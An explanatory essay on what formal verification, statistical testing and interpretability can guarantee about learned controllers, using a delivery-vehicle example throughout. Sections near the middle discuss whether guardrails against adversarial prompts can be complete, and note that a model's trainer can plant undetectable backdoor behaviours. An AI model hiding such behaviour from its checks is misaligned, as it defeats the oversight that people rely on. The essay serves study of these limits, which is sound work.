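# What formal verification and interpretability can guarantee about learned probabilistic control systems

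## What it means to guarantee a learned controller's behaviour

A learned controller, such as a driving network or robot policy, is a trained model that maps sensor input to beliefs and actions, and its actions change what it senses next. Engineers train these models on recorded or simulated experience because nobody can write the program by hand. For example, there is no known list of rules for determining from the pixels of a street scene that someone is crossing. The trained controller therefore comes without a specification of what its parts should do. Engineers normally check a program against such a specification.

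Formal verification is the strongest kind of check for conventional hardware and software. It means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification. Whether anything comparable is possible for a learned controller depends a good deal on what "guarantee" means.

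### The loop from sensor to action

A small self-driving delivery vehicle on city streets, for example, might use a neural network to turn each image from its forward-facing camera into a probability that someone is on the pedestrian crossing ahead. A further step turns that probability into a braking command. The operator wants the vehicle never to enter an occupied crossing.

Four equations describe the arrangement, in a notation close to the one that Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use for vehicles of this kind:

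z(t) = p(x(t)),  b(t) = n(z(t)),  u(t) = h(b(t)),  x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the world at step t: the vehicle's position and speed, and the positions of the people nearby. The camera p produces an image z(t) of that state. The network n produces the belief b(t), the control rule h produces the braking command u(t), and the physics f produces the next state, from which the camera takes its next image. (Strictly, f also depends on what the pedestrians decide to do, which the vehicle does not control.)

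Engineers call the whole arrangement, taken over time, the closed loop. Unlike a network that labels photographs, a controller in a closed loop affects its own later inputs, so a small error can grow. If the vehicle brakes late at one step, the next image comes from closer in, perhaps from a position that was rare in the training data, and the next belief may be worse than the last.

### The four parts of a guarantee

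*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Wing writes this as E, M ⊨ P, which means that in environment E, model M satisfies property P. For trained models, Wing adds the data D, including unseen data. A reader also needs to know how strong the claim is, meaning whether exceptions are impossible or only rare. So a guarantee has four parts: the system covered, the specification, the assumptions about the world, and the strength of the claim.

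A guarantee may cover the network alone, the network with its camera and brakes, or a whole fleet. Even "the network" is ambiguous. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while a real chip rounds, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They deliberately built networks whose behaviour changes in a chosen hardware and software environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. This shows that a proof about the ideal network does not necessarily hold for the network running in the vehicle.

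The specification is the exact mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of a module that recognises humans could be, and advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. A requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down and doesn't refer to any learned component. "Never enter an occupied crossing" is nearly as easy, though someone has to decide whether a person with one foot on the kerb occupies the crossing, and whether a bumper over the line counts as entering.

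A proof about a controller concerns a model, and it applies to the real system only under certain assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this as an implication: if the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions hold of the real system and its surroundings, then the real system satisfies the guarantee. If an assumption fails, the theorem remains true but no longer guarantees anything about the real system. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. More than half of the category labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model. Only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception, where one would want most of the detail for a vehicle that relies on a camera. They also found that many safety results hold only from a declared set of starting states.

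The main division in strength is between a bright-line guarantee, a claim that a stated behaviour never occurs under stated conditions, and a probabilistic guarantee, a claim that it occurs with at most a given probability under those conditions. Even a small probability can mean regular failures across a fleet. Suppose that the vehicle enters an occupied crossing once in a million hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would then do it about every ten days. Claims based on test data must also allow for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write such a claim as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, which means that the error rate is at most ε with a confidence of more than 1 − δ.

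### Four claims about one vehicle

Someone who says that the delivery vehicle is "guaranteed safe at crossings" might mean any of the following.

| Claim | System covered | Specification | Assumptions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The network | b(t) is at least 0.9 for every image within a small pixel change of certain photographs of occupied crossings | The images that matter lie in that set | No exceptions |
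| Path | Network, camera, brakes and vehicle | From any listed starting state, the vehicle does not enter an occupied crossing in the next 200 steps | Camera, road and pedestrians behave as the model describes | No exceptions |
| Rate | The vehicle on its delivery routes | At most one entry into an occupied crossing per million hours | Future hours resemble the test hours | A bound on frequency, with a stated confidence |
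| Mechanism | The computation inside the network | The output depends on people visible in the image | The experiments cover the kinds of image that matter | As strong as the experiments |

The output claim does not imply the path claim. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs almost 9 metres to stop. If a parked van hides a crossing until the vehicle is 6 metres away, the vehicle can hit pedestrians there even if the network is right about every image.

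ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers compressed an early version of its rule table into 45 small neural networks. Most of the verification work on those networks concerned single outputs, for instance that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flight paths. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that every command was carried out immediately and that the intruder flew in a straight line. They then searched backwards from near-collisions to see whether any permitted starting state led to one, and usually found such a state in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's track, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

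The path claim also doesn't imply the rate claim. If a proof assumes that pedestrians move at 2 metres per second or less and that the lens is clean, the failure rate on the street depends on how often children run and lenses get dirty, and on what the vehicle does when that happens. A theorem about the model doesn't provide this information. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes the dependence explicit by linking a safety probability computed from a model to a separate statistical claim that the model is valid in the new environment. Cameras are particularly difficult to verify because a closed-loop proof needs a mathematical description of every component. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images, so the proof applies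 to that model rather than to the real camera. One of its test cases is a braking system in a driving simulator.

A low failure rate is poor evidence that no unsafe path exists. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations of ACAS Xu encounters in which the two aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. A batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 0.07 unsafe encounters on average, so most batches would have contained none. Unsafe paths still existed, some at aircraft speeds far above those of any unsafe encounter found in simulation.

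Inferring a controller's mechanism from its failure rate fails for another reason, which is that a controller can perform well in testing while relying on the wrong cue. Suppose the crossings on the delivery routes have beacons that flash when a pedestrian presses a button, and the network has learned to detect the beacon rather than the pedestrian. If the beacon flashes whenever people cross during testing, the failure rate will be excellent, but the vehicle could hit someone once a bulb blows. Learned controllers do pick up such shortcuts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a driving policy, trained to copy a human driver, whose camera view included the brake indicator on the dashboard. The policy learned to brake when the light was on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly but reverses cause and effect. That mistake would show as soon as the policy drove by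 itself, because no human would be braking to turn the light on, whereas the beacon mistake could go unnoticed for years. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) collects further examples, including policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and notes that each has so far needed either its own fix or costly additional demonstrations from the human expert.

A correct account of a network's mechanism does not prove the claim about its outputs. The network may rely on exactly the right features and still give a probability of 0.3 for a person in a grey coat at dusk.

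### What each method examines, and when to trust a verifier

Formal verification examines a mathematical description of the system in every case the specification covers. It ends in a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

Statistical testing uses the failures in a sample of runs, on the road or in simulation, to bound how often failures will occur in further runs drawn in the same way.

Interpretability researchers trace or alter the computations inside the network to find out what its output depends on.

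A formal verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Szász and colleagues observe that if a verifier searches for counterexamples and approves any system for which it finds none, it is complete but not sound. Ordinary testing is also complete but not sound, because safe vehicles always pass but unsafe ones sometimes pass too.

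Most practical verifiers give up some completeness. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, allows a verifier to answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Many methods compute a set somewhat larger than the true set of possible outputs, because the larger set has a simpler shape. If the larger set stays inside the permitted region, so does the true one, which proves the property. If the larger set extends outside the region, the method can't tell whether the true set does too. The soundness theorem in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) guarantees that no path from the starting set reaches the unsafe set within the stated number of steps, but only when the tool returns a certified controller. The tool may also return "unknown". For a limit that must never be crossed, failing to certify some good controllers is better than approving bad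 ones, as an unsound verifier can. Hardness results limit how far anyone can avoid those failures.

A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, which awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result against 3,164 instances solved, while an early-stage tool had 955. Agreement between tools is weak evidence that they are right when the true answer is unknown, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, hidden from the usual attacks, and checked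 whether verifiers wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. They found bugs in three well-established tools, including α,β-CROWN.

### Uncertain beliefs and fixed rules

The vehicle's behaviour can be certain even though its belief is a probability. A trained network with fixed weights is an ordinary function, so the same image gives the same number, apart from rounding effects. Wing calls learned models inherently probabilistic, which is a fair description of what their outputs mean and of the data behind them, but the computation need not involve chance. A controller that picks its actions at random can still always follow a fixed rule, provided that every action with a non-zero probability obeys it.

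The rule "whenever b(t) is 0.001 or more, brake" relates two quantities inside the vehicle's computer. An engineer can check the control rule h for every value of b(t) from 0 to 1, which gives a bright-line guarantee about the vehicle's own commands. The guarantee holds no matter how wrong the belief is, as long as the hardware works.

"Never enter an occupied crossing" is harder to guarantee, because it is about people in the street, whom the vehicle detects only through b(t). Suppose the network is well calibrated, so that when it outputs 0.001, someone is on the crossing one time in a thousand, and likewise for other values. A vehicle that enters 200 crossings a day, always with b(t) below 0.001, could still enter an occupied one as often as once every five days on average. A lower threshold makes this rarer, but at a threshold of zero the vehicle brakes permanently.

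Bensalem and colleagues judge guarantees without exceptions infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. This is a serious objection to guaranteeing rules about the street, but it has little force against rules about commands. An operator can choose a rule about commands that protects pedestrians and is easy for the network to follow, such as stopping fully before every crossing and driving across it at walking pace. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large robot models, deployments often rely on measures of this kind: low speeds, fenced-off operating areas and human supervision. More ambitious schemes would have a separate verifier check actions against a specification and a model of the world.

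Fixed rules also have a drawback. Anthropic, which sets a few "hard constraints" for its Claude language models, says that such rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can apply badly in situations nobody anticipated. For example, a vehicle that must brake whenever b(t) reaches 0.001 will brake even when its rear wheels are on a tram line.

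## What theory rules out, and under which assumptions

Some limits on guarantees come from the sensors, and improving the network cannot remove them. Others come from logic or from the amount of computation needed to check a network. These are easier to misread because most of them apply to a checker that must handle every possible system, while an engineer usually needs to check only one.

### Crossings that look alike

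Consider the delivery vehicle's camera in fixed conditions, say a wet November evening. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of its images when the crossing is empty, and P₁ the distribution when someone is on it. Any braking rule, whether a neural network or a perfect reasoner applies it, amounts to a set A of images on which the vehicle brakes. The miss rate is the share of occupied crossings at which the vehicle fails to brake, 1 − P₁(A). The false-braking rate is the share of empty crossings at which it brakes anyway, P₀(A). Adding them gives

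miss rate + false-braking rate = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set. The bracket therefore can't exceed TV(P₀, P₁), whichever set A the engineers choose:

miss rate + false-braking rate ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

Braking exactly when an image is likelier under P₁ than under P₀ achieves equality in the bound, so no stronger bound holds. Randomising the decision on doubtful images doesn't help, because a randomised rule's error rates are averages of the error rates of fixed rules.

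Suppose the distance is 0.999, so the two rates add up to at least 0.001. If each of 10,000 vehicles meets 200 crossings a day and one in ten crossings is occupied, the fleet meets 200,000 occupied and 1.8 million empty crossings daily. If the engineers limit false braking to one in 10,000 empty crossings, the fleet misses at least nine in 10,000 occupied crossings, or 180 a day. If they accept 1,620 needless stops a day, the minimum falls to 20 misses a day. A better network can approach these minimums but cannot go below them.

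To miss nobody, the vehicle must brake on every image that an occupied crossing can produce. How often it then brakes at empty crossings depends on the shape of the noise as well as on the distance. Suppose each image carries a single score, which averages 0 for empty crossings and 6.58 for occupied ones, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1 around each average. The distance between the two score distributions is then 0.999. But bell-curve noise can take any value, so an occupied crossing can produce any score, and a vehicle that never misses anyone has to brake at every crossing.

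Suppose instead that the noise never exceeds 3.5 in either direction. Occupied crossings then score at least 3.08, so the vehicle can brake at any score of 3.08 or more and stop needlessly only at the few empty crossings that score between 3.08 and 3.5. If the noise never exceeds 3, the scores of occupied and empty crossings don't overlap, and the vehicle can avoid all errors. Never missing an occupied crossing therefore requires either bounded noise or a vehicle that also brakes at empty crossings. The bound is an assumption about the world that mud on the lens can make false.

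Extra observations help a great deal if they are independent. With four independent scores, the overlap in the bell-curve example shrinks from one in a thousand to about one in 20 billion. But consecutive video frames are far from independent, because a grey coat at dusk looks almost the same a tenth of a second later. Radar or a second camera angle may add more information than another frame, and the bound then applies to the combined readings.

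### Why checking a network can take so long

Even with perfect sensors, we would still have to check the network. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier must decide whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output.

Computer scientists classify such problems by how the solving time grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are called the hardest in NP because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. The standard example is 3-SAT. Given a formula such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d), the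 task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every bracketed clause true.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the argument and repaired them. One gap was in the proof that the problem is in NP. The natural evidence for a violation is an input that causes it, but Katz and colleagues had not shown that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a suitable short input or show that none exists. The difficulty is in finding the right list, because a network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, which for 300 ReLUs is more than the number of atoms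 in the observable universe.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, they turn a 3-SAT formula into a network:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The last layer adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the total is m only if every clause is true.

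The specification must exclude fractional inputs, because three inputs of one third also satisfy a clause. It can do so by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) = ε for each input x, where ε is small. This equation holds exactly when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that decides whether the total can reach m therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. If it did so quickly for every network, it would solve every problem in NP quickly.

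Sälzer and Lange need only very simple networks for this, with one hidden layer, one output, and weights that take one negative value, zero and one positive value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the matching result for safety proofs. Showing that no violation exists is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, even with one hidden layer and one output. The known results are worse for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

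These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges. The hard networks have logic puzzles built into them, and there is no obvious reason why a driving network should. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the problem remains hard when a little random noise is added to the weights, so the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among them. The proof starts from formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, and the gap between them makes the margin between safe and unsafe networks grow in proportion to the number of clauses m. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on every weight then changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). So no sound and complete verifier can be fast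 on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly.

Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks, and experience with those is more encouraging. The winner of the 2026 verification competition solved most instances by branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards many of them at once.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported

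NP-completeness implies only that, if P ≠ NP, no verification algorithm runs in polynomial time on all networks. To estimate more precisely how slow verification must be, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) concluded that, if the hypothesis is true, brute force is essentially the best possible way to verify a ReLU network. Such a network divides its input space into regions, on each of which it is linear, and a brute-force verifier goes through all of them. For ℓ layers, d inputs and at most k neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows roughly like k^((ℓ−1)d).

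The exponential time hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that consists of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm's running time is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), and that exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Claims of exponential running time that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported, including the claim that brute force is essentially optimal for ReLU networks. Fortnow points out that they may still be true, but they need new proofs. Froese and colleagues also proved NP-hardness results, which still hold because they never depended on the hypothesis.

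The new algorithm also doesn't make any verifier faster. Szeider calculated from its parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers used in practice. The algorithm also gives nothing new for NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic bit by bit would probably add too many as well.

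P versus NP remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expects that P ≠ NP but doubts that anyone will prove it soon. The answer might matter less to engineers than expected, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people have in practice.

### Rice's theorem and the single program

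A ReLU network always finishes after a fixed number of operations, but programs in general may run for ever. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem covers only what a program does. It is easy to decide, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

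An example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every control program, whether it ever commands full throttle. Take any program M that sends no throttle commands, and write a new program that runs M and then commands full throttle. The new program commands full throttle exactly when M finishes, so the algorithm could decide, for every such M, whether it finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

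The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, a short proof shows that a program consisting only of the command "brake" never commands full throttle. The theorem also allows a verifier that may answer "unknown", because such a verifier does not have to decide every case.

A given verifier can't prove some safe programs safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the verifier's axioms and command full throttle if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but the verifier can't prove it. This limit is real, but a delivery vehicle's controller doesn't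 need to include such a search.

Rice's theorem has little bearing on the vehicle's network, because the network performs the same number of operations on every image. If the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is also piecewise linear, then 200 steps of the closed loop are equivalent to one much deeper network. An algorithm can answer both questions in principle, though it might take far too long.

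### Gödel applied to guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the filters that stop an AI system from acting on forbidden requests. Vassilev argues that for any policy, some prompts will evade it. Vassilev's article appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, and NIST presents it as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack.

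The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and Vassilev argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them. If a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, then output x. The program would need only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program would be much shorter than n bits yet output x, which contradicts the statement. So when n is large, the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

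That reasoning is sound, but the unprovable statement is about how far someone could compress the prompt, not whether the prompt breaks the policy. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a guardrail that recognises and blocks the prompt. Suppose the delivery vehicle accepts three commands from its dispatcher, "stop", "go" and "return to depot", and rejects every other string. It then blocks all of the infinitely many forbidden strings, even though no checker can prove how incompressible most of them are.

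To support Vassilev's conclusion, a theorem would have to concern guardrails that also let through a wide range of useful requests. Großmann cites a result closer to this by Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The long record of successful attacks, many of which exploit the ambiguity of ordinary language, is reason enough to follow this advice.

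*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's article and comes closer to control systems. Hasan uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the size in bits of the smallest program that prints the string x. Here x encodes one decision (the input, the output and the policy), and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that any given sound verifier can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is sufficiently large. It follows that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity.

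The corollary doesn't follow, because only the second half of the statement creates the obstacle. For example, the delivery vehicle's rule is "whenever b(t) is 0.001 or more, brake", and a decision could consist of a very noisy image, a belief of 0.5 and a braking command. The noise makes the decision's complexity enormous. A verifier can't prove that the complexity is enormous, but it can confirm that the decision complies by comparing two numbers. The same holds for any policy that a program can check case by case. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision. This is often a good idea, but it would be impossible for a compliant decision that had no proof in the verifier's formal system.

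### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be all of sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means running in time polynomial in the system's size. For ReLU networks, this already follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal adds a statistical theorem that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete over the full range of inputs, even if P = NP.

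In the proof, the verifier submits inputs to the system and observes the outputs. A tractable verifier has time for only finitely many such queries. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of queries, there are an aligned system and a misaligned one that produce the same outputs. The verifier can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same verdict. It is unsound if it approves both and incomplete if it rejects both.

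The argument works for a verifier that can only make queries. But Agarwal defines the verifier as receiving the system itself, so it can read the weights. In Agarwal's running example, each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 for inputs x greater than θ and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester whose queries all fall elsewhere can't distinguish them. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and tractable.

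Even a tester without access to θ would do better than the example suggests. Agarwal places the queries outside the critical interval, but a tester who knows the limit would query x = 0.05. The answer is 1 for θ = 0.04 and 0 for θ = 0.06, and it settles every case except θ = 0.05.

Agarwal's further claim that the statistical barrier is independent of the computational one is false for verifiers that read weights. If P equalled NP, a sound and complete verifier of this kind could decide in polynomial time whether a given ReLU network meets a specification made of linear inequalities.

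In an experiment accompanying the theorems, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 on a square region. Agarwal then applied interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The method certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square but was inconclusive for those covering 64 per cent or more. This mainly shows how coarse the method is, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. A computer can check this network exactly, because 32 ReLUs in one layer divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each.

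The remaining limits are that exact verification is NP-hard and that sample size determines how much anyone can conclude from black-box testing. Agarwal is also right that developers should state which of the three properties they have given up and which inputs their guarantee covers.

### Systems built to be provable

The results about programs and networks apply to arbitrary systems that are finished before verification begins. Engineers can instead design a system with its proof in mind. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide alignment for arbitrary models. They argue that designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and that alignment should come from the architecture rather than from checks on a finished model. They would also require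 every system to reach a final state within a finite number of steps, which removes the halting problem.

If the last operation in the vehicle's software replaces any commanded speed v near a crossing with the smaller of v and 5 km/h, a one-line proof shows that no higher command gets through, whatever network is used. The choice of network can also make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Froese and colleagues study how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Computing this maximum is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, but for networks that compute convex functions it takes polynomial time under one common way of measuring the changes.

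The reply is less useful when the hard part is the specification itself, as it is for recognising pedestrians. The sensing bound also applies to provable architectures.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that the guarantee may not last. An algorithm can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether the next version will still be safe. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of staying safe after a modification. It has the same gap, since a system can refuse every modification that comes without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such schemes and reasonably regards them as sacrificing generality. The sacrifice is small for a delivery vehicle, because its weights can stay fixed between updates and the operator can verify each update as a new system.

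Buying a finished network from someone else is riskier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours in it that nobody can feasibly detect. A sound verifier would never approve a network whose planted behaviour broke the specification, but it might run forever or answer "unknown". The buyer then couldn't tell whether the network was dangerous or just hard to verify.

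## Proofs about the network by itself

The simplest proofs about a learned controller cover only the network, without the camera, the brakes or the street. They treat the network as a function f and show that for every input x in some set X, the output f(x) lies in a permitted set Y. For the delivery vehicle, X might contain every image within a small pixel change of one photograph of an occupied crossing, and Y every belief of 0.9 or more that the crossing is occupied. Researchers use the term local robustness for a claim about all small changes to one input.

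Nobody could test such a claim image by image. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image may stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, X contains 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵. Verifiers cover them all by calculating with sets of values instead of single values.

### Intervals, lines and cases

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

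h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ − h₂

The task is to prove that y is never below −0.5.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂ is −1, and the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂ is 2, so y lies in [−1, 2]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. y could reach −1 only if h₁ were 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h₂ were 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it doesn't track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls errors of this kind "stupid mistakes" but adds that set-based methods work well in practice.

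Linear relaxation keeps that record by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. For h₂, write s = x₁ − x₂. The graph of ReLU(s) is flat up to 0 and then rises, so between s = −1 and s = 1 it never goes above the line that joins its two ends, (s + 1)/2. Substituting this for h₂ gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −0.5

This is just enough to prove the property. In general, if s ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(s − l)/(u − l), and any line αs with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The best slope depends on the property. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, and the "α" in its name refers to them.

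Some verifiers instead use zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, so errors from the same input can cancel. Using more unknowns tightens the bounds but slows the calculation.

To prove something stronger, say that y is at least −0.1, the verifier has to consider cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies between 0 and 2.

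So y lies in [0, 2], and this range is exact because the input (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 1) gives 2. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because in the first case the plain intervals for h₁ and h₂ are still [0, 2] and [0, 1], which give a lower bound of −1 on y. The bound improves only because x₁ cancels in the symbolic expressions.

### Splitting only where necessary

A ReLU needs to be split into cases only if its input is positive at some points in X and negative at others, as with h₂ but not h₁ in the example. Branch and bound, which most leading verifiers use, starts by computing bounds for the whole region. If these prove the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one case where its input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes new bounds for each. Fixing one ReLU often settles others, and the verifier drops a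 subproblem as soon as its bounds prove the property. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to the technique that uses these sign conditions when computing the bounds. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input region into smaller boxes can work better.

Most tools also search for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards worse outputs, since a single bad input disproves the property. NeuralSAT, another competitor, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, it records which of those states caused the contradiction and doesn't try them together again.

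An engineer can also hand the problem to a general-purpose exact solver. For h₂, this takes one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h₂ ≥ 0,  h₂ ≥ s,  h₂ ≤ a,  h₂ ≤ s + 1 − a

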